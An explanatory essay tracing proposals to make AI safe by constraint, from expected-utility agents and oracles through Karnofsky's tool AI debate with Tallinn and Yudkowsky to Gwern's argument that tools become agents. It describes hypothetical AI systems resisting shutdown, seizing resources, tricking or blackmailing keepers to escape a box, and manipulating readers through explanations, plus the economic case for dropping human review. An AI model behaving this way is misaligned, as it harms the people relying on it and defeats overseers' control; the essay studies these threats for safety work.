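# From tool AI to guaranteed-safe AI: how proposals to make AI safe by constraint changed, 2012 to 2025

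## What it means to make an AI safe by constraint

Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm have two broad ways of trying to prevent it. They can give an AI system good values, so that it uses its abilities in ways that suit the people around it. Or they can limit the system by removing its means of acting, giving it only small tasks, blocking its access to parts of the world, or refusing to run any plan that has not passed a check. Researchers who take the second approach are trying to make AI safe by constraint, and since about 2011 they have proposed a new design every few years. Each design is easiest to understand in light of the kind of machine its author feared, which around 2010 was nearly always an agent that maximises expected utility.

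### The expected-utility agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal and carries them out. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has an exact version of this. Give every possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Then score each action by the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, counting likely outcomes for more than unlikely ones, and take the action with the highest score. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is:

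$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $A$ is an action, $O$ is the set of all outcomes and $o$ is any one of them. $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The sign $\sum$ means to add up the products for all outcomes.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains, because the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't, because the walker is dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

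The formula does not restrict what the utilities measure, which could be human welfare, chess games won, or the number of paperclips in existence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He claimed only that such combinations are possible, not that anyone knows how to give a machine a chosen goal. If he is right, a system's skill at planning is no evidence that it will pursue good goals.

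*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007; in print February 2008), argued that self-improving systems would end up close to maximising expected utility, whatever their original design. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, illustrated the reasoning with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without getting anywhere better. By the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of microeconomics, any agent that does not act as if it were maximising some expected utility is open to losses of this sort. Omohundro thought a machine able to inspect its own code would find and remove such flaws before any competitor could profit from them.

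Bostrom was less sure about that step. An agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that declines to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. So agents do face pressure toward the formula, but other considerations compete with it. Omohundro's argument also starts from a disputed definition of an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) that this definition assumes the point in dispute, since software can also work as a tool.

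### Why a stated goal goes wrong

The obvious way to make a maximiser safe is to give it the right utilities, and the umbrella example shows why this is hard. Suppose the chance of rain and the order of preference stay the same, but the utilities change to 4 for staying dry with the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker goes out without it. A person writing a goal for a machine therefore has to rank the outcomes correctly and also get the differences between their utilities right, including for outcomes nobody has thought of yet.

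In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment. (Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which was the main organisation concerned with this problem.) An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and permanently enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles it is given. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each replaying one pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it would kill everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they only want to lie on the ground, since real human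 desires are incoherent and conflict with one another. Rules work no better, because a machine ordered never to harm a human has no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

These are intuition pumps, as Muehlhauser and Helm called them, and they cannot prove that no statement of human values would ever work. They do illustrate that the disaster requires a genie that is both literal and immensely powerful. A literal machine with little power might ruin a dish by polishing it until it is as thin as paper, but its owner can replace the dish. Work on good values tries to fix the literalness, while work on constraint tries to limit the power.

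### Instrumental goals

Omohundro's main claim was that a machine pursuing a badly stated goal would not leave people alone, which makes the mistake more serious. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The more usual term now is instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else.

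His example, worked out most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), was a chess robot whose utility rises only with the number of games it wins against good players. A roboticist comes to unplug it. If, for illustration, the robot would win another 1,000 games by staying on and has a one in ten chance of stopping the roboticist, resisting yields an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 more wins, compared with none if it lets itself be unplugged. The robot therefore resists, and because its utility function has no term for the roboticist's safety, the violence of the resistance doesn't change the calculation. The robot would protect its goal for the same reason. Caring about checkers as well would make it play less chess, which is a loss under its current utility function.

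Money and computing power also help the robot at chess, by giving it more search, more books and better tutors. In Omohundro's example, the robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get them. This involves no human malice or fear of death. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason, remarking that one would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reasons to do so.

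In his more careful version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. Even a goal that looks small may not limit what an agent does. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep recounting them with ever better equipment, because each check makes success slightly more certain and no other action scores higher. But Bostrom allowed that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for using them, or that has rivals of similar strength.

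Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht, dismissed Omohundro's whole line of thought as misguided. The chess example is open to that complaint, because an ordinary chess program searches only through positions on a board. The power cable is not on the board, so the program will never find it, however well it plays. The robot in Omohundro's argument has a model of the world that includes the cable and the roboticist, searches through actions in that world, and has some means of carrying them out. His conclusion depends on all of those features. Most proposals for constraint start from some version of the idea that a designer might leave any one of them out.

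### The oracle

The most familiar early proposal was to take away an AI system's means of acting by making it an oracle, a system whose only output is answers to questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the fullest early study of this idea and of ways to control an oracle.

An oracle is attractive because people can check its answers before acting on them. An agent asked to cure a disease would act on its own, by whatever means score best. An oracle would describe a drug, and chemists could then study the description, test the compound on cells, ask further questions or drop the matter. Because the oracle affects the world only through answers that people review, they don't need to write a complete theory of human values beforehand and only have to recognise a bad answer.

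Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle AI might well be safer than an unrestricted one, but still dangerous because its answers influence the world. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release. Its answers could also cause harm without any such plan. An oracle whose goal is accurate forecasting may score well by predicting that a bank will fail, because publishing the forecast starts a run on the bank.

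Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a question-answering AI good enough to be worth having must already be a powerful optimiser, because it has to choose what to think about, which information to gather and which of countless possible answers to give. If human values do not guide that process, he saw little comfort in the fact that the AI only "wants to answer questions". On this view an oracle is a constrained agent, and its keepers' safety depends on how well the constraints hold.

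### Good values or limits

Muehlhauser and Helm argued that a machine's goals should match ours before it improves itself past the point where anyone can control it. They thought this might be the only lasting solution, though their paper is mostly about how hard it is. Omohundro argued against constraint directly, telling an audience in 2008 that "there are a million ways to get around constraints." If modifying itself would serve a system's goals, he argued, it will treat a ban on self-modification as a problem to solve. If its access to its code is blocked, it will work around the block, and if it is given an aversion to changing its code, it will build a second system to do the work instead.

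That argument is strong against constraints on a maximiser that has reasons to get around them. It is much weaker for a system that was never searching for ways to change the world, because nothing in such a system is working against the constraints. This distinction matters for every proposal that came after the oracle. Some designers contain an agent, while others try to get useful work out of a system that is not an agent and then have to show that it isn't one and won't become one.

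An older argument for limits comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote as warning in 1984 that the wider the range of methods we leave to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Narrowing the methods helps even when the goal is slightly wrong. But a system with fewer methods may be slower or less capable than a rival without limits, and may lose out to it. Critics have raised this objection against every constrained design.

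The two approaches overlap and can be combined. Omohundro wanted machines with cooperative goals and a system of enforced laws around them. A constraint also usually reflects some values, because somebody has to decide which outcomes it should rule out. Proponents of constraint hope that a list of things an AI must not do will be much shorter and much easier to agree on than a full account of what people want.

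### Five questions to ask of a design

The proposals differ in vocabulary and mathematical ambition, and two designs with similar names can work quite differently. Asking the same five questions about each proposal makes them comparable. The oracle can serve as the first example.

1. What does the searching? Some component has to look through possible plans, moves or answers and pick out good ones. In an oracle this is the AI itself, and its search may range as widely as any agent's.
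2. What acts? With an oracle, people do, on the strength of what they have read.
3. What do the designers bound? It might be the output, the size of the task, the time and computing power, a region of the world, or the set of acceptable results. An oracle has a bound on its output and on nothing else, which is why Yudkowsky's doubt bites.
4. Who or what checks? A person can read the answer, another AI system can criticise it, or a program can verify a proof about it. An oracle's reader can check a train timetable. A ten-thousand-step plan for an economy is another matter.
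5. What must people still trust? For the oracle the list includes the isolation of the machine, the judgement of its readers, and the absence of any motive behind the choice of answers. A better design may shorten this list, or it may only move an item from one component to another.

### The proposals in order

- 2011 to 2012: tool AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposes software that works out and displays options but executes none of them.
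- 2019: comprehensive AI services. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replaces the single general agent with many systems that each perform a bounded task.
- 2022: boundaries. Andrew Critch proposes describing safety in terms of the borders that separate living systems from their surroundings.
- December 2022: the Open Agency Architecture. David Dalrymple proposes checking an AI's policy against a formal model of the world before anyone runs it.
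- 2023: the open agency model. Drexler divides proposing, criticising, carrying out and monitoring plans among separate AI systems, and people choose among the plans.
- 2023 to 2024: guaranteed-safe AI. Several groups of researchers, Dalrymple among them, combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.
- 2024: Safeguarded AI. A British government research agency starts funding an attempt to build such a system.
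- 2025: Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

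## Tool AI: the exchange of 2011 and 2012

Karnofsky worked out the idea of tool AI in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who valued the Singularity Institute's work. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute as a charity, and Karnofsky doubted that its research would apply to the AI systems people would really build. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) talked by phone on 10 May 2011 and carried on by email until late June. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the call too, and suspected that the Institute's concepts simply wouldn't fit whatever happened.)

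On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of various actions should have to take any of them, when it could report its findings instead. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might do damage, since a powerful system could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky thought this assumed a machine that rewrites its own code and seeks out resources. He compared prediction with arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost overnight by using faster and more reliable hardware to run procedures that people already understood. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he saw no reason why they couldn't program that too.

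### Karnofsky's program

His first sketch had two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. By 18 May he had expanded it into a planner, which he called GMAGI, for "Google Maps AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people.) The longer program goes as follows.

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky supposed that this takes about as much understanding as one person has of what another wants.
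2. A loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, which is a fixed list.
3. For each action, `prediction_function($action, $data)` works out what would happen. The data are fixed as well. They are more than any person could process, but the program does not go out and add to them.
4. The scoring rule gives the predicted outcome a number.
5. If the number beats the best one so far, the program stores it, along with the action that earned it.
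6. When the loop ends, `report($leading_action)` displays the winning action, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Suppose three routes to an airport take 40, 35 and 50 minutes, and the user wants a short trip. The program stores the first route, replaces it with the second, passes over the third and displays the second. In symbols, everything before the display amounts to

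$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a, D))$$

where $A$ is the list of actions, $D$ is the data, $f$ is the prediction function and $U$ is the user's scoring rule. The expression $\arg\max$ means the action that gives the highest value. This is nearly the rule that an expected-utility agent follows, with one predicted outcome for each action in place of an average over many. An agent could run the same loop, so the only thing that makes Karnofsky's program a tool is its last line.

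Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function had to do something existing people and computers could not. He asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function.

### The master program

Tallinn's best argument applied even to a powerful predictor that never tries to improve itself or to act. Somebody could still connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the predictor for the data packets that would leave the least oxygen in the atmosphere if sent over the internet, and then sends them. The predictor still only answers questions, but the two programs together choose actions for their expected effect and carry them out, which makes them an agent. A master program could also query the predictor for improvements to the predictor's code and install them. Tallinn thought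 this could happen through a bug as easily as through malice.

Karnofsky granted most of this. Asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets may achieve less than a healthy person with money. He had already called the system enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person seizing power with it than about a runaway machine. His defence was that somebody would have to choose to add the loop, just as somebody would have to connect Google Maps to a car before it could drive one, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted. He argued that even a greedy owner would ask the system for superweapons and read the answer, and would not want to let a machine rewrite itself beyond recognition.

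The master-program argument is sound and assumes little, and nothing about the predictor's motives. It shows that a tool stays a tool only as long as nobody with a copy changes the last line, but not that the tool endangers a careful owner who never writes the loop. Karnofsky's forecast about temptation has held up badly. In the discussion under *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), one commenter observed that people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known statement of the economic case for agents.

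Tallinn also complained that the prediction function was "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept every possible problem. By then they had agreed to discuss a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming, and neither of them knew how it would work inside. Karnofsky replied that considering an action means estimating its consequences without performing it, as people do in their heads, and that computers work through complicated formulas all the time without interfering with anything. Tallinn had asked earlier what would stop the system from drawing on more and more resources to answer a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Karnofsky's comparison is fair for a formula, but it no longer helps if predicting the world well requires research, because a system that does research has to decide what to work on and which resources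 to use.

They ended by comparing probabilities. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident, barring other disasters, that the first AGI would be a GMAGI *and* that it would have no harmful side effects *and* that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the combination below 10% just because it contained so many "ands", and probably below 1% once he counted other evidence. The arithmetic supports his doubt, since three conditions hold together with probability 0.99 only if each has a probability of about 0.997, given the ones before it. At 0.9 each, the total falls to 0.73. However, this only counts against someone who is sure that research on agents will be useless. A person could accept Tallinn's figure and still think a tool is safer to build.

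### The public case of May 2012

A year later, in a post on Less Wrong, a discussion site that many of the Institute's supporters used, Karnofsky gave his reasons for not recommending the Institute. He first considered the alternative to a tool, an AGI designed with goals that the Institute believed to be safe. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of catastrophe on switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He wanted a kind of AGI that people could test as they went along.

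Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool. It considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. A utility function could describe this behaviour, as it could any behaviour, but the software doesn't act to maximise some quantity in the world, so it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He then expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two instructions.

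| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out which action would do most for a parameter P, given the data D | The same |
| 2 | Display that action, its likely intermediate results and the other high scorers | Carry out that action |

The tool uses P in the first step's calculation, but it has no instruction to make P large. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He also distinguished the tool from the oracle discussed in the Institute's circle, which was either a dangerous agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

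All of this depends on programmers being able to separate the two steps. Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud, but it could just as well have listed its candidates with their scores. Karnofsky suggested, with less confidence, that intelligence consists of listing options and scoring them before doing anything. If he was right, Tallinn's master program would also be easy to write, since a programmer who can replace "carry out" with "display" can change it back.

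Karnofsky had heard three replies in conversation. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that self-improving software had not led to many explosions so far, and that programmers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a new tool at the end. The second point is good, though somebody would have to check that the result was still a tool. He also argued that any software able to improve general intelligence would already be a strong AGI that people could use as a tool. This argument relied on a view from the emails that people would copy the brain's method of prediction onto better hardware, a method that took millions of years of trial and error to develop. He had supported that view with chess, where people had written the superhuman programs themselves instead of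 letting a program learn from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn superhuman chess from the rules alone. Karnofsky had allowed that this was possible in a game whose rules we fully know, so AlphaZero doesn't settle the general case, but it removes his main example.

Other people pointed out that scoring options well may take more data, and that gathering data is a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can display what it would collect and why, and people can decide. As trials went well, people could stop reviewing particular kinds of collection. This answer is consistent, but every experiment still under review has to wait for a person, and each review dropped under his plan moves the system slightly from tool toward agent.

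The remaining reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky said that anyone so reckless would not stop to install a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against such people. This answers the Institute, whose research would not have helped either, but it does not defend tool AI against the objection. In an early form of the competition objection, one reader of Karnofsky's post imagined the year 2080, when a student with $200 could buy enough computing power to build an agent, and asked whether anyone would want to depend on a gentleman's agreement not to build one.

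In terms of the five questions from the previous section, a tool AI's software searches for a plan and people carry it out. The designers limit the data and the final step. The user checks the plan by reading the display, so they must trust that the display is accurate, complete and not chosen for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky's reply focused on that last requirement.

### Four unexplained parts

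Yudkowsky answered in June 2012. He thought that "just show me the plan" sounded safe only because it was in English, and that it would look much less safe once someone tried to write it as mathematics. In the 2011 program he found four components that he called magical, a term of art meaning that nobody had said how they work:

- something that understands what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions
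- a search that finds a good plan without looking at every plan
- something that explains the plan to the user.

Karnofsky had thought only the world model needed a real advance. His program has no search step because it loops through every action.

No real planner can score every plan. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are $10^{20}$ plans, and a computer scoring a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route either, and said he would start with a standard method called A\* search if he were building it. A\* always extends the partial route with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the travel time so far and $h$ is an estimate of the time remaining. If $h$ is never too high, A\* finds the fastest route. A version that runs faster multiplies $h$ by a number $w$ greater than 1, but guarantees only that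 the route takes at most $w$ times as long as the fastest one. With $w = 1.5$ and a best possible route of 100 minutes, any route of up to 150 minutes meets the guarantee, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the driver sees.

General problems are harder because there may be no good estimate to guide the search. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but nobody has a perfect way to measure how far one position is from another. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that the answer to the kind of problem people would bring to an AGI will depend partly on the scoring rule and partly on which answers the algorithm can easily reach.

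He is right that a correct scoring rule doesn't determine the answer. How much this matters for safety is less clear. A route that takes 150 minutes instead of 100 is a nuisance, and the argument about search doesn't imply that the errors will be harmful. But nobody can predict the plan by reading the scoring rule, so the user has to judge the plan itself.

Yudkowsky also used the Rubik's Cube to answer the idea of copying the brain's predictive method. No human brain produces 20-move solutions with its built-in way of planning. People found them by studying the structure of the problem and writing new programs, so a tool that outdid people would also have to do original computer science and write code. This is a strong argument against Karnofsky's hope that a system could be brilliant at everything except improving systems like itself.

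### Plans that nobody can check

If the chess computer Deep Blue told a player to move a pawn or lose the game, the true answer to "Why?" would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, Yudkowsky argued, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would even fold as promised. After a dozen such answers, the user would be trusting the tool without being able to check its answers.

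The chess example is better than the protein one, because biologists can test a protein they can't explain, just as chemists could test the oracle's drug. This is the sort of feedback Karnofsky had in mind. Such tests don't help with plans that can't be tried on a small scale, such as a plan for a whole economy, or plans whose harm shows only at the end. A commenter under Karnofsky's post made the same point about plans that people follow without understanding them, and added that most of the benefit of an AGI would come from such plans.

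Karnofsky answered in the discussion that ordinary software had solved this problem many times. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route drawn on a map told him what he needed. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. He expected that keeping parts of his own designs readable might account for 30% of the total trouble. Neither had evidence about systems of the relevant kind, since none existed.

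Even a readable summary of a plan has to leave out most of the plan's effects, because there are too many to list. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. To mention the music collection but leave out the position of each ash, the software needs a specification of what the user cares about. Writing that specification is much of the problem of stating human values, which the tool was supposed to avoid.

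### The cheap cure

Yudkowsky used an example from a Less Wrong reader to illustrate what could go wrong with the obvious repair, which is to reward the system for explaining its plans well. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

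Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an honest answer would name a drug that costs $5,000 and works nine times in ten. If the system's score rises with the reliability of its forecasts and falls with the cost of the cure, the grim forecast scores higher than the honest answer, because it is nearly 100% reliable and there is no drug to buy. Yet the grim forecast comes true only because the system made that forecast.

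Yudkowsky argued that each attempt to specify a good explanation leaves another way to score well by influencing the reader. If the system is rewarded for good outcomes regardless of accuracy, it may tell the patient something false when believing it would lead to what the system counts as a good result. If it is rewarded for the patient's happiness, it could score well by talking the patient into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

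This can happen only if the system chooses its words by predicting their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's program, as he wrote it, need not do so, because it ranks actions the user might take and displays the result afterwards. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that the prediction function is ambiguous: it could estimate what follows if people carry out an action, or what follows if the computer outputs that action. The grim forecast isn't a treatment, so it is a candidate only on the second reading, where it may rank first.

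So a safe tool has to keep planning separate from both acting and explaining, whereas Karnofsky had argued only for separating it from acting. Yudkowsky doubted that planning and explaining could stay separate. Explaining something means choosing one of many possible explanations so that the listener ends up with true beliefs, and he suspected that people do this by reasoning about the effects of their words. He allowed that someone might build a planner whose thoughts humans could read, without the planner reasoning this way, but he expected that to be hard. The example therefore shows that displaying a plan isn't inherently harmless, but not that every system that explains will manipulate. Drexler later tried to avoid the problem by dividing the work among systems with bounded tasks.

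Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argued that the safety of a tool AI depends almost entirely on how it summarises its plans. A superintelligent tool's best plan will be a long list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, not a line that reads "kill all humans", so people will know what it amounts to only from the description that comes with it. A badly designed rule for writing descriptions might label a lethal plan as a cure for everyone. People can't fix the rule by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what plans the samples describe. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought better than nothing.

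He added that if a plan begins by killing named people one after another, its users will notice and stop, so the plan won't achieve its goal and the tool won't rank it highly. The plans that do rank highly will be ones that people can't stop or never want to stop, including plans that seduce them. Like the cheap cure, this argument depends on the tool scoring plans by what will happen once it displays them. If the tool instead scores plans as if somebody will carry them out in full, it no longer selects for seductive plans, but it also loses much of its ability to tell a practical plan from an impractical one.

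### What the reply left open

Yudkowsky also defended the Institute against the charge that it had neglected tool AI. He argued that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or the other well-known people who had thought about the problem, and that he could hardly answer every proposal that someone found obvious. He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software is normally a tool. Operating systems reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In his view, people notice the software that advises them and overlook the rest. Even if tools turned out to be the best approach, he thought building one would take much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

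Several readers felt that Yudkowsky's reply missed the point. One objected that Google Maps takes two endpoints and returns a route without modelling the driver, so nothing he had said about manipulation applied to it. On this view, he had dismissed a wide range of possible tools because a small part of that range was dangerous. Another reader answered that the argument was about AGI, and that "tool" did not simply mean a program with one narrow skill. The second reader interpreted Karnofsky more accurately, since Karnofsky wanted a tool that could cure diseases and even work out how to make agents safe. But the first reader had a good reason to study how far a narrow tool could be extended before it became dangerous, and Yudkowsky did not address that question in his reply.

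Another commenter on the same objection read Karnofsky as making the modest claim that tools might be much safer than agents, largely because people get feedback before anything happens, and that tools therefore deserved more investigation. Nobody refuted this. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential". Armstrong thought a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, because people can spot-check its summaries and stop a plan partway through, and he preferred to work on oracles. The exchange refuted the belief that a general planner is safe by default if it only displays its plans, but it didn't settle how much safer a tool would be than an agent.

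### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky later led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that took up AI risk as one of its causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled having wondered why so few experts seemed worried about the goals of advanced AI. He had guessed that they had a good reason they weren't bothering to explain, and the difference between tools and agents had been a strong candidate. After getting to know people in the field, he concluded that there was no established body of experts on the question.

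His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), discusses the objection itself. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond to it with anything like his distinction, which made him think the distinction was less likely to matter. He had also learned more about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, building an effective agent looked much easier and faster than building an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

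With the second of those reasons, Karnofsky conceded a good deal to Yudkowsky on whether people could read a tool's reasoning. But he did not say that the argument about an easy cure or the one about manipulation had persuaded him. He doubted whether anyone could build a transparent tool with the methods that were succeeding, though he said he still saw some potential in the approach.

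## Why tools tend to become agents

By 2016 Karnofsky had come to think that machine learning made agents easier to build than tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began that year and later extended, goes further, arguing that users and designers will keep finding reasons to turn even a good tool into an agent. One reason is economic, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person. The other is that a system that can choose its own computations and data also gets better at answering questions, so an agent would outperform a tool even at the task tools are supposed to suit.

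### The human bottleneck

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. Suppose human review takes up a share $h$ of each cycle of work, and the machine's share of the work becomes $s$ times faster. The whole cycle then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

$S$ stays below $1/h$ however large $s$ becomes. If review takes five hours of a ten-hour cycle, a machine that works ten times faster cuts the other five hours to half an hour, and the cycle falls to 5.5 hours. If review takes only one hour, the same improvement cuts the cycle to 1.9 hours.

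| Review's share at the start | Machine's steps speed up by | Whole cycle speeds up by | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing yet | nothing yet | 2 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 1.98 times | 101 times |
| 10% | nothing yet | nothing yet | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 12 times |

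The last column matters most. If reviewers take one hour of a ten-hour cycle, dismissing them raises output by only 11%, and the owner would be foolish to risk much for that. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, the same hour is 92% of the cycle, and dismissing the reviewers multiplies output by twelve, though they are no slower or worse than before. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision would limit trading to at most twice its present speed, however fast the algorithm became. At that point a firm might prefer an AI that makes worse decisions, as long as it makes them fast enough.

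Gwern adds that people eventually introduce at least as many errors as they catch. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, the person's choices among the program's suggestions helped until about 2007. After that, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won. This is good evidence about chess, but it carries over less well to safety review, where the reviewer is there to stop a rare disaster and can be worth keeping even if the average decision gets slightly worse.

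Amdahl's law also assumes that every piece of work waits its turn for review. A company can shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers, checking only a sample, or approving a plan once and letting the steps run. But reviewers are expensive, and the other two options save time by checking less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a news report from June 2026, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic reportedly called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

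### Choosing what to learn from

To illustrate the argument about intelligence, suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 degrees and then move to 250 or 750. Ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range and $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Gwern cites the general result for toy problems of this kind, which is that choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

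Real systems show the same advantage. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself. Programs trained only on human games could also fail badly against strategies so poor that no human in those games had tried them. Learning from a fixed record is even harder for a robot arm, because random movements almost never end in a successful grip and the record would contain few examples to learn from.

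Gwern applies the same idea to "actions" inside a computation. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, or which examples to train on next, and each of these choices tends to improve results. But this use of "actions" is too broad. A network that concentrates on one part of a photograph does not affect the world, and Karnofsky's tool could do the same without breaking its rule against carrying out plans. AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board, and the finished program could display its moves as easily as play them. The argument is strongest against tool AI where learning requires experiments in the real world, because a tool gets no new data there until a person agrees to collect it.

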